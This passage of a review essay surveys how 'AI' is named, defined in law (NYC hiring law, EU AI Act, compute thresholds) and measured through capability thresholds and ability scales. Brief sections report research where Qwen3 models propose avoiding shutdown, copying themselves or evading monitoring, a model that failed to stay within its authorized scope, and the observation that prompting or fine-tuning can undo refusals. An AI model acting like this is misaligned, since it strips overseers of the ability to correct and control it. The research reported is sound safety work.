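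The second experiment, with 622 people, put six of the terms into a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version, the system assigns Chris to check a machine part in a factory, using data on how often parts have broken down. In the other, it evaluates his performance in a call centre from the content and tone of his calls. Others read that a human manager did the same thing. Each participant read one version with one term and rated trust and fairness from 1 to 7. Each group had 40 to 48 people.

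| Who or what made the decision | Trust, evaluating Chris | Fairness, evaluating Chris | Trust, assigning work | Fairness, assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | 4.61 | 5.80 | 5.38 | 5.96 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.05 | 4.60 | 5.56 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 3.74 | 4.73 | 5.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 3.38 | 5.14 | 5.67 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 3.41 | 4.86 | 5.89 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 3.15 | 5.28 | 5.91 |
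| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 3.00 | 4.94 | 5.62 |

When the system evaluated Chris, people trusted "artificial intelligence" least and a "sophisticated statistical model" most. The gap of 1.19 points is nearly one standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, which is a large effect for a change of name. The result also goes against the fear that "AI" makes people trust software too much. An employer who wanted workers to accept automatic monitoring of their calls would have done better to follow the critics' advice and describe the system in statistical terms. However, the word "sophisticated" may account for part of the gap, since none of the other terms included a favorable adjective.

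The order changed with the task. For assigning work, "statistical model" came last on both measures, and the terms' scores were much closer together. The choice of term made no significant difference on a third measure, seven questions about whether the procedure was just.

"Automated system" is the term closest to what Bender and Inie recommend. Its scores for trust and fairness did not differ significantly from those of "artificial intelligence" in either task, but the groups were too small to show that the two terms are equivalent. For trust in the evaluation task, the results are compatible with about a quarter of a point less trust in the "automated system" to about three-quarters of a point more.

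Langer and colleagues took their story from a study by Lee, who had found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an "algorithm" that assigned work. They got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with the other four terms, including Lee's "algorithm", people trusted the manager significantly more. The researchers concluded that studies of attitudes to "AI" and studies of attitudes to "algorithms" may disagree partly because of the words in the questionnaire.

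### Human verbs and plain ones

Inie and colleagues tested descriptions instead of names. They invented eight pairs of similar products, such as two driverless vehicles or two tools for lawyers and juries. For each product they wrote an anthropomorphic description and a plainer one. For example, a restaurant app either "understands your dining preferences" or "creates a model of your dining inclinations". In other anthropomorphic descriptions, the product was an agent that chooses and monitors, had a brain and neurons, or talked with the user.

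Across two studies, 954 people chose which product they would trust more from each pair. One product in each pair, picked at random, had an anthropomorphic description, and the other had a plain one. When people thought of themselves as the user, they chose the anthropomorphic description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, a 51 to 49 percent split that chance could easily produce (p = .14). The split was also 51 to 49 when the question was which product would give its users better output. The paper reports a p-value of .09 for that result, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about .20. With nearly 5,000 choices on each question, a strong overall preference for human-sounding descriptions would have shown up.

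People did prefer one type of wording for some products. In the first study, they favoured descriptions with verbs of thinking for two recommendation apps and two personal assistants, but plain descriptions for two military drones. The researchers then applied the types of wording to different products. Verbs of thinking no longer had any effect when they described a language tutor or a clothes-shopping service, while people again favoured human-sounding descriptions of the personal assistants, this time with verbs of action. The product seems to have mattered more than the type of wording. Gender, education, income group and knowledge of computers made no significant difference. Age did, but the oldest groups were very small and their results went in opposite directions.

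Participants' optional comments showed that plain language can lead people to think a product doesn't use AI. An e-mail assistant called Cameron was "powered by artificial intelligence" in one version and by "automatic pattern matching" in the other. One reader of the second version would "trust it more than any AI" with their data. A legal tool's "neural networks" became "weighted networks" in the plainer version, and one reader of that version thought the tool was probably more accurate because it did not use neural networks. These readers wanted to avoid AI, but the plainer wording led them to choose it. Only a few people made this mistake, but a company could exploit it.

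The study is a weak test of dropping the word "AI", because several plain descriptions kept it. The plain version of one drone was still "AI and ML-powered", and the plain version of a driverless truck still "never gets tired or distracted". Participants also had to choose one product even if they distrusted both, and many said they had chosen the less bad option. So the results show which description people preferred but don't measure how much they trusted either product.

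### Understatement, old associations and broad words

Neither experiment measured how people use a system, such as whether they check its answers, and neither tested the term "probabilistic automation". Langer and colleagues also published their results before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and "artificial intelligence" may now suggest something quite different to people. The evidence on the remaining objections to a new name is therefore indirect.

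One objection is that "automation" understates what some systems do. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to reduce its bill for rented computers. The agent reads the invoices, produces a plan, finds that it lacks permission for one step and looks for another way to get the same result. A manager who thinks of this as automation may imagine a fixed sequence of steps, like a dishwasher's, and never ask what else the agent could try. Advocates of the term can answer that people can automate open-ended work too, and that adding "probabilistic" indicates that results vary. But a slot machine's results also vary, so "probabilistic" doesn't convey that a system can plan.

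Williams and Tobin-Miyaji would say that calling AI "automation" understates little. They deny that AI systems can act as agents in any meaningful way, and cite a report that 95 percent of businesses' AI pilot projects had produced no financial return. But a program may plan competently and still produce no return, because it costs more than it saves or does a job the business did not need. Langer's participants rated an "automated system" as somewhat less capable than "artificial intelligence", but they were rating the terms alone. The lower rating might be a useful correction for a simple scoring program but a mistake for the agent in the example.

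A new label can also take over the associations of the old one. "Toilet" was once a euphemism, and people later wanted euphemisms for it. If newspapers replaced "AI" with "probabilistic automation", readers would soon learn that the two meant the same thing and might attach the same hopes and fears to the new phrase. The comments about Cameron show that this does not happen at once, since some readers did not connect the plain description with AI. The similar scores for "automated system" and "artificial intelligence" in the call centre may mean that people were reacting to the idea of a machine judging Chris, whatever it was called. Both experiments recorded only first impressions, so they cannot show what happens to a new term after years of use.

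Finally, a broad word can be useful even if the things it covers have little in common. "Vehicle" is the right word for a sign that closes a road to bicycles, buses and tractors. "AI" can be useful in the same way. Bender declines to define the term in an encyclopedia article, but starts the titles of all seven main sections with "AI is", because a critic of an industry needs a name for what it sells.

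The comparison is limited because people know how bicycles differ from tractors, while many do not know how a hearing-aid program differs from a chatbot. Few people would conclude from a good bicycle that tractors had improved, but Bender worries that success with either program makes claims about the other more believable. Neither experiment tested this, because participants never read about one system and then judged another. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same hearing-aid story, one with the word "AI" and the other with "statistical modelling", then asking both whether they would trust software to rewrite the Social Security Administration's code.

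## Laws written without the term "artificial intelligence"

A vague word in a law can leave a company unsure whether it has to obey. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, therefore argues that legislators should not use "AI" to specify what a law applies to. He writes that they could use the term if they had a good enough definition for that purpose, but he doubts that one exists.

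### Six requirements for a legal definition

Schuett takes his requirements for a legal definition from EU and American law and from good legislative practice. The definition should cover everything that needs regulating and nothing else. It should be precise and understandable to people without expert knowledge. It should be easy to apply, using only information that people normally have, and it should still work after the technology changes. Some of these requirements are binding. EU law must not go further than its purpose requires, for example, and American courts can strike down a statute so vague that people have to guess at its meaning.

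Existing definitions of AI do badly on most of the requirements for a legal definition. If AI means a system that achieves goals, it includes a program that plays board games, which doesn't need regulation. The same definition may exclude a driverless car that often fails to notice pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goal. If AI means a machine that does what would require intelligence in a person, a court has to decide what intelligence is, a question that psychologists at two symposia could not settle.

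Some legal scholars reply that laws contain many imprecise words that courts manage to apply. Schuett answers that vagueness is a matter of degree and that "AI" is among the vaguest terms. He adds that leaving the definition to judges would only give them the same problem, though he accepts that they might be better at solving it.

He recommends that legislators start from the risk they want to reduce and name its causes. The cause may be a technique, such as reinforcement learning, which trains a program with rewards and can lead it to exploit loopholes in how it earns them. It may be a use, such as driving on public roads, or a capability, such as moving physical objects. Schuett rated each kind of definition, and admitted that his ratings were subjective:

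| Does the definition... | "AI" | Techniques | Uses | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoid covering too much? | No | No | Yes | No |
| avoid missing risky cases? | No | No | No | No |
| give precise answers? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| make sense to non-experts? | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| take little effort to apply? | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| survive technical change? | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

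A law scoped by capability alone would cover too much, because an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move objects. None of the approaches reliably catches every risky case, so Schuett prefers to combine them and gives a law on facial recognition as an example.

Suppose legislators worry that facial recognition makes more mistakes with women and some racial groups, and that the police might arrest the wrong person. Schuett's law would apply to facial recognition systems for law enforcement that use supervised learning. Facial recognition here means automatically processing images of faces to identify, verify or categorize people. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs with people's names.

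Applying these conditions does not require deciding whether a system is intelligent. A police program that learned from named photographs and searches driving licence pictures for a suspect's face meets all of them. A phone that unlocks for its owner does not, because it has nothing to do with law enforcement, and neither does a police camera that reads number plates, because it does not process faces.

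However, the condition about supervised learning would exempt a similar program trained on unlabelled photographs, even though it might misidentify people just as often. Each added condition excludes some harmless systems but may also exclude some harmful ones. Here the legislators would do better to name only the use.

### A hundred policies and a pocket calculator

In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 Wayne Law Review article, Weitzel examined one hundred laws, strategies and agreements on AI from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies. Thirty-two of them do not define AI. Fifty-four mention autonomy or decision-making, forty-six mention learning or adapting, and thirty-six describe AI as imitating some human attribute, usually intelligence.

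Weitzel concludes that most of the definitions "lack a basic understanding" of AI, which makes them inapplicable, vague or too broad. He calculates that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would count a dollar-store calculator as AI, and his abstract uses a sundial as the example. Thirty-one of the definitions describe AI as making inferences or reasoning, but the policies never explain what "infer" means. If it only means getting new information from old, a sundial infers when it turns the angle of the sun into the hour.

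This result depends on reading the definitions literally. A judge would probably not fine the owner of a sundial, but would have to find the reason outside the definition.

In a more serious example from Weitzel, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, described AI in 2019 as working towards "human-defined objectives", and several governments copied the phrase. Weitzel points out that a system that had escaped human control and was pursuing other goals would not fit this description. A law that used the description would therefore stop applying to such a system when the law was needed to restrain it.

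Like Schuett, Weitzel doubts that one definition of AI can serve every law. He advises legislators to decide whether they would rather risk covering too much or too little. For autonomous weapons he would accept a definition that is too broad, since failing to regulate a dangerous weapon is worse than regulating a harmless one. For telemarketing he would prefer a narrow, specific one. Legislators could also avoid the problem by regulating AI companies or particular harms.

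Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024), in *How VADER is your AI?*, want to fix the definition of AI. They score definitions partly by checking them against examples of AI, other software and work from outside computing. None of the proposals they assessed from the United States, Britain, the EU and Brazil passed their test. The American bill they examined, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, failed even though it refers to automated decision systems instead of AI. They say the only non-AI computing systems it excludes are "passive computing infrastructure".

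### Spreadsheets in New York

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or helps to make them. The New York City Council set up a task force on the city's use of such systems in 2017, after campaigning by civil society groups. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, describes how the task force got stuck on what the phrase covered. At one hearing, a city agency objected that the proposed definition might include formulas in spreadsheets. By the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force had given up its wider aims and was trying only to define which systems needed oversight.

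The agency's objection was reasonable, but excluding formulas would have been a mistake. The same formula could add up an office's paper orders or a family's points for public housing, and only the second use could leave someone without a home. O'Shaughnessy gives an example from Britain, where regulators used an algorithm to work out pupils' grades from teachers' assessments and historical data after the pandemic stopped school exams in 2020. The algorithm relied on decades-old statistical methods, yet protests over its results led senior civil servants to resign.

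O'Shaughnessy recommends starting with a broad definition and letting regulators narrow it where necessary. The task force's experience supports both parts of that advice. The term "automated decision system" doesn't specify which decisions matter, even though it sounds more specific than "AI".

### The law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, these employers must have had the tool audited for bias within the past year, make information about the audit public and notify candidates. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

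The law still uses the term "artificial intelligence", listing it in its definition beside machine learning, statistical modelling and data analytics. While DCWP was drafting its rules, a commenter asked the agency to delete "data analytics" and "statistical modelling". The agency kept both terms but limited the whole list to techniques in which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and the weight given to each. A spreadsheet formula with weights that a manager chose would therefore fall outside the law.

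The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rules, it does so if the employer relies only on its score or ranking, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two employers rent the same program to score applicants. The first gives the score a weight of 40 percent and the interview and work sample 30 percent each, so it must have the program audited. The second gives the score 30 percent and the others 35 percent each, so it needs no audit as long as it never lets the score overrule other conclusions. The program may be just as biased in the second case, and an applicant cannot tell which employer she is dealing with.

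Few employers published audits or notices. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, reported finding audit results from only five companies. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes a larger search, in which 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found 18 published audits (about 5 percent) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3 percent).

The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. If they found no audit for an employer, it might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that the law did not cover its tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have put its report where nobody could find it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

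An employer may also have good reason to keep an audit private. The law sets no limit on bias, but federal officials use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule. If a tool selects 50 of every 100 white applicants and 35 of every 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7, which is below four-fifths and may prompt an investigation. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination case could cost much more. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which may mean that employers with worse results did not publish them.

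Enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective" in December 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in two years. The law remains in force, and the agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

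New York's experience shows a problem with Schuett's ratings. He considered definitions by use easy to apply because the necessary information is easy to get. Employers know how much weight they give a score, but applicants and researchers do not. Schuett also suggested naming specific capabilities, including making decisions without human involvement. A law limited to that capability would have worked even worse in New York. It might not have covered anyone, because the researchers knew of no vendor whose tools replaced human judgement completely.

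The city could have covered every program that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives the result, without writing a law about "AI." SHRM, an association of human resources managers, reports that an earlier draft covered most such tools and that the council narrowed it late in the process.

### The EU's general term and its lists

The EU's AI Act of 2024 kept the general term. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition covers such systems whether or not they adapt after people start using them.

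Weitzel argues that Minecraft and Microsoft Word both fit this definition. The Act's preamble adds that inference goes beyond "basic data processing", which is meant to prevent such readings. Weitzel replies that Turing showed how a simple machine that reads and changes one symbol at a time could carry out any computation, so even the largest language model only does a large amount of basic data processing.

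That reply proves too much, because a building code can distinguish a house from a pile of bricks even though every house consists of simple materials. The preamble also excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so a court would have a reason to exclude most of Minecraft. It would have a weaker reason to exclude Word, which uses a statistical model to suggest how to finish a sentence.

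Even if Word is an AI system, its maker has few duties under the Act, because most duties depend on lists of uses. The Act bans some uses, such as tracking emotions at work or school, with exceptions for health and safety. It classes others as high-risk, including recruiting staff, grading exams, judging creditworthiness and dispatching ambulances. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Schuett called the term "AI" in the 2021 draft an "empty shell" because the draft's lists of techniques and uses largely determined what the law would cover.

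The definition of AI matters more in the final EU AI Act, which dropped the list of techniques. A program now has to count as AI before the list of uses matters. Grading exams is on that list, but the Act would cover something like the British grading algorithm only if the algorithm's statistical formula "infers" the grades. If it doesn't, pupils would lack the Act's protection because of how the program works, even though they would suffer the same harm.

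Lists can also be hard to apply. Some products, including marine equipment, are high-risk because other EU laws require safety approval for them. Weitzel notes that a developer wanting to know exactly which marine equipment this covers would have to read international maritime conventions.

Most of the high-risk rules have yet to take effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Courts have therefore had little chance to test the definition where it matters most.

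### Counting computation instead

A list of uses does not suit a system that people can use for almost anything. Schuett recognized this problem with AGI. He thought its generality was too vague to define, and suggested naming capabilities that might lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement. He defined that capability as an agent's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly, which also describes a chess program that gets better by playing against itself.

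Some legislators use a numerical threshold instead. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The model's developer must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Developers can estimate the number before they start. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about

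6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is over the EU's threshold.

A threshold like this makes it clear which models a law covers without defining intelligence. It also applies to a model, which is easier to separate from other software than a "system" that uses code from dozens of sources. But training computation only roughly indicates what a model can do. Weitzel points out that OpenAI's o1 model improved mainly by computing more after a user asks a question, which a training threshold does not count.

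Training cost is an even less stable measure. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Less than four months after the bill passed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that beat several leading models in the company's own tests. DeepSeek said the model had cost about $5.5 million to train, though some people doubted the figure. California's later law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, keeps the 10²⁶-operation threshold but has no minimum training cost.

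To keep its computation threshold current, the EU lets the European Commission change it and also consider benchmarks and the number of users. A computation threshold replaces the phrase "powerful AI" with a measurement, but it doesn't specify what the model might do or how it might be used. Developers' own safety policies usually name particular dangerous capabilities instead.

### "Super Intelligence" in Washington and Beijing

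The American government began using a grander term in September 2026, when President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

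NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". No penalty depends on which systems are superintelligent, so the term has no legal effect and judges will not have to decide what it covers.

A few days earlier, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, Washington had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US said both sides had agreed to the term. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but China's statement referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

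The two governments can hold the same talks under different names, since neither name creates an obligation. They would have to agree on a name if the talks produced a treaty. A treaty on "AI" could apply to a program that ranks job applicants, while one on "super intelligence" might not apply to any existing system.

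## Capability thresholds and ability scales for AI systems

Some AI researchers now write about capabilities instead of "intelligence" in their own papers. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, avoids "intelligence" because it has no agreed definition and may "smuggle in biological priors", assumptions that fit living things but perhaps not machines. For instance, readers who assume that anything intelligent wants to survive will conclude, without evidence, that an intelligent machine would resist shutdown. Hoscilowicz instead discusses capability under a stated test procedure.

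He distrusts the terms "deception" and "awareness" for similar reasons. If a language model writes that it would hide its actions from its operators, he does not treat this as evidence of an intention, because nobody has a convincing theory of how such models work inside. He regards "deception" as only a label given to certain answers under a scoring rule.

His experiment shows that the rule can work. He gave models from the Qwen3 family 76 scenarios in which a system might avoid shutdown, copy itself or evade monitoring. He added to each prompt either an instruction to keep working without interruption or one to be open and accept shutdown, and another language model classified the answers. With one of the larger models, 82 percent of answers proposed such behaviour after the first instruction and 3 percent after the second. This comparison shows how much a short instruction changes the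 answers, and readers don't have to decide whether the model wants to survive.

The rule was harder to keep when he compared models. To find out whether more capable models are harder to control, he had to rank his six models by capability. He put them in a rough order, with the larger "Thinking" model at the top. Because he ranked them on overall capability rather than on any one task, "more intelligent" would have meant much the same as "more capable".

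### AGI as a research goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should be equally specific about their aims. They think the term "AGI" makes people believe they share a goal when they do not. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But according to press reports, under its agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could meet either definition without meeting the other.

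The meaning of "general" is just as unsettled. Some researchers use it for a system that does many tasks, others for one that succeeds at tasks it was not trained on, and others for one that accepts many kinds of data. A developer who promises a general system can put off deciding which of these is worth having. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this "generality debt" because someone must do the postponed work later, when it takes more effort. Engineers also have trouble testing a product under normal operating conditions if it is supposed to work in any conditions.

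Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think it is useful for people to disagree openly about what privacy and fairness are. But they object to the term "AGI" because it presents a choice of values, such as whether profit is a good measure of progress, as a technical target. The few companies that can afford enough computing power then have the most influence over that choice.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state highly specific goals, pursue many of them at once and give more people a say in setting them. An alternative is to define AGI better. In 2023, for example, Morris and colleagues proposed grading progress towards AGI in levels, as engineers grade the automation of cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that people often embrace AGI because they want a single goal for the whole field, which conflicts with pursuing many. They also think that the words "intelligence"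 and "generality" would continue to encourage hype, however carefully researchers defined them.

The second reply is stronger than the first. A field with many goals could include a general system among them, as long as it did not make that system its overriding goal. Specific goals can also be the wrong ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the long neglect of neural networks as a case in which a field sidelined good research for bad reasons. But the industry was then investing in expert systems, which were highly specialized, so more specificity would not have prevented the mistake, though more variety might have. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also propose that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be supporting and benefiting human beings, which is even harder to test for than AGI.

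### How a safety threshold works

Companies that build the most powerful AI systems name dangerous capabilities in documents called safety frameworks. For each capability, the company describes one or more levels, called capability thresholds, at which it commits to particular safeguards. It also chooses tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold.

OpenAI's framework has two capability levels for cyberattacks. In the 2025 version, a model reaches "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it needs them during development as well.

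In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High, which the model's system card (a developer's report on tests and risks) describes as a precaution. Reuters reported that in August the company said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It named Astra its first Critical model on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing it to selected organizations two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

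OpenAI could make all these decisions without settling whether Astra was intelligent. Naming the capability also helped it choose the safeguards, because a company that knows its model can break into computers knows which requests to restrict. It couldn't work that out from knowing only that the model is highly intelligent.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help for people with a basic technical education who want to make known kinds of weapon. CB-2 concerns help for more expert groups in making novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

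Both statements can be true, because a model could be very useful to a well-funded weapons laboratory without enabling it to make a novel weapon of that severity. But an outsider cannot tell from the wording alone how much more help would have crossed the threshold. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, complain that safety evaluators associate capabilities with levels they have never defined or scaled. The complaint about definitions is unfair to OpenAI and Anthropic, since both describe their levels in words, but the complaint about scales is right, because nobody can say how far Critical is above High, or whether High in cyberattacks is comparable to CB-1.

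A capability threshold also leaves out how a model tends to behave. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. A company that tested only what its models can do might miss a problem like this.

### Rating tasks and systems on the same scales

Safety frameworks name only a few dangerous capabilities. The OECD attempted a fuller vocabulary in 2025 with its AI Capability Indicators, which are for policymakers who want to compare AI with human abilities. There are nine scales:

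- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition and critical thinking
- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- manipulation of objects
- "robotic intelligence"

Each scale has five levels, and the highest represents human-level performance. Experts placed the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale, but those ratings are now out of date.

An education ministry can use separate ratings to see that AI has advanced further in language than in handling objects, which a single rating would hide. But "problem solving" and "creativity" are nearly as broad as "intelligence", and the last scale still uses that word. The ministry also cannot calculate from a system's level how likely it is to succeed at a particular task.

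Zhou and colleagues designed their scales to make that calculation possible. *Nature* published the work in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The researchers rate what a task demands and what a system can do on the same scales, which run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, identifying relevant information and working out what other people believe, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, features that make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more skill with numbers. The researchers also record how hard each answer is to guess.

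Each level on every scale has a description with three example questions. GPT-4o used the descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and agreed on joint ratings, which had an average correlation of .86 with GPT-4o's.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they used only questions that demanded no more on any other scale, and plotted the model's success rate at each level of demand. They fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve, which falls from near-certain success to near-certain failure as demand rises. A model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

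An invented example shows how to use such a profile. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4 in medical knowledge and 3 in identifying relevant information. Suppose also that its chance of success depends on the highest demand in a question, as follows:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × (ability − demand)))

The number 1.5, which is also invented, determines how steep the curve is. For identifying relevant information, where the ability is 3, the formula gives:

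| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 95% | 82% | 50% | 18% | 5% |

A nurse pastes forty pages of notes into an AI assistant and asks for the right dose of a drug. The task requires arithmetic at level 2 and medical knowledge at level 3, but finding the patient's weight and kidney results in the notes requires search at level 4. The assistant has an 18 percent chance of success, and the profile shows that search is the cause. If the nurse pastes in only the relevant lines, the search demand falls to level 1 and medical knowledge becomes the highest demand. The assistant's medical knowledge is one level above what the task requires, so its chance of success rises to 82 percent. That is still too low for a hospital, but the nurse now knows that better search would help more than better arithmetic.

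Abilities of this kind have an advantage over benchmark scores because they don't depend on how many hard questions a test includes. Llama answered 62 percent of the natural-science questions correctly. If the researchers had included 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, its score would have dropped below 40 percent, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Researchers also need only one model's answers to measure its abilities, whereas Spearman's g requires scores from many people.

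### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. They trained a statistical program on each model's past results, using only the 18 demand ratings and the guessing figure for each question. They compared it with two programs that used the wording of the questions: a language model fine-tuned for the task and a simpler program that used numerical summaries of the words.

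Each figure is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Coin tosses would score .50, and perfect predictions 1.00.

| Information used | Familiar kinds of task | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | .84 | .81 | .75 |
| Wording, language model | .84 | .79 | .69 |
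| Wording, numerical summaries | .81 | .74 | .48 |

The demand ratings were no more accurate than the language model on familiar kinds of task, but they lost less accuracy on questions from a benchmark that was new to the program. This is evidence that the scales measure something that carries over from one test to another. Readers can also understand a demand rating, but not the inner workings of the other programs.

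The results are weaker for strong models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, the figure fell from .85 on familiar tasks to .71 on new benchmarks. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, and they propose to extend the scales beyond level 5. Models have improved much since o1, so the shortage is probably worse now. All the questions were in text, and few involved acting in a changing situation, so the study provides little evidence about agents that work for hours with other software.

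There may also be more scales than necessary. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the ratings predicted success about as well as all nineteen. The longer list could still help explain failures, because a rating that adds little to the average prediction may be the one that matters for the nurse's question.

### What a model does and what it can do

Hoscilowicz considers capability "clearly observable", unlike intelligence. But an observer sees only what a system did on particular occasions. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, explain why this is not enough to establish a capability. Their example is an imaginary man, Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may have the skill and still make mistakes in a badly lit room. He may also sort every vase correctly without the skill, if he has seen these vases before, or if he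 is separating worn vases from well-kept ones and the forgeries happen to be worn.

Test results can understate or overstate a language model's abilities. A model that fails a question may succeed when the prompt includes worked examples or asks it to reason step by step. A model may also answer correctly because it has memorized the test data. Researchers who tested GPT-4's causal reasoning found that it had memorized most of one standard data set.

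Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". Trying, in their sense, does not require a will. A model is trying to add if the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at addition. Suppose it answers 57 when someone asks for 23 plus 34. An evaluator can replace 23 with 24, which should change the answer, and replace "plus" with "added to", which should not. A model that is following an earlier instruction to answer "57" to everything will fail the first check, so its correct answer is not evidence that it can add.

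This account is useful for safety tests because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly affects how often a model tries to do something harmful, not whether it would succeed if it tried. As evidence, they note that a clever prompt or a little further training can undo the refusals. If a model refuses every request for a cyberattack, an evaluator therefore cannot conclude that it is unable to carry one out. Similarly, a perfect filter on a model's answers would make the product safe, but anyone who stole the model and ran it without the filter would have the full capability.

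If training worked so well that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech, most people would say that the model could not produce it. The definition might still count the model as capable, because it might succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest an amendment, but they are unsure whether "it would succeed if it tried" is even true or false when "try" means so little. They also accept that evaluators may have to examine a model's internal workings to find out what an answer was aimed at. On this account, an evaluator cannot identify a capability without some view of the model's aims, although Hoscilowicz adopted the term "capability" partly to avoid guessing at them.

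Evaluators can prove that a model has a capability by finding conditions in which it succeeds. If they find none, they may not have searched long enough. A company that waited for proof before adding safeguards would often add them too late, so OpenAI had good reason to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability before it was sure the model met that threshold.

### Several meanings of "capability"

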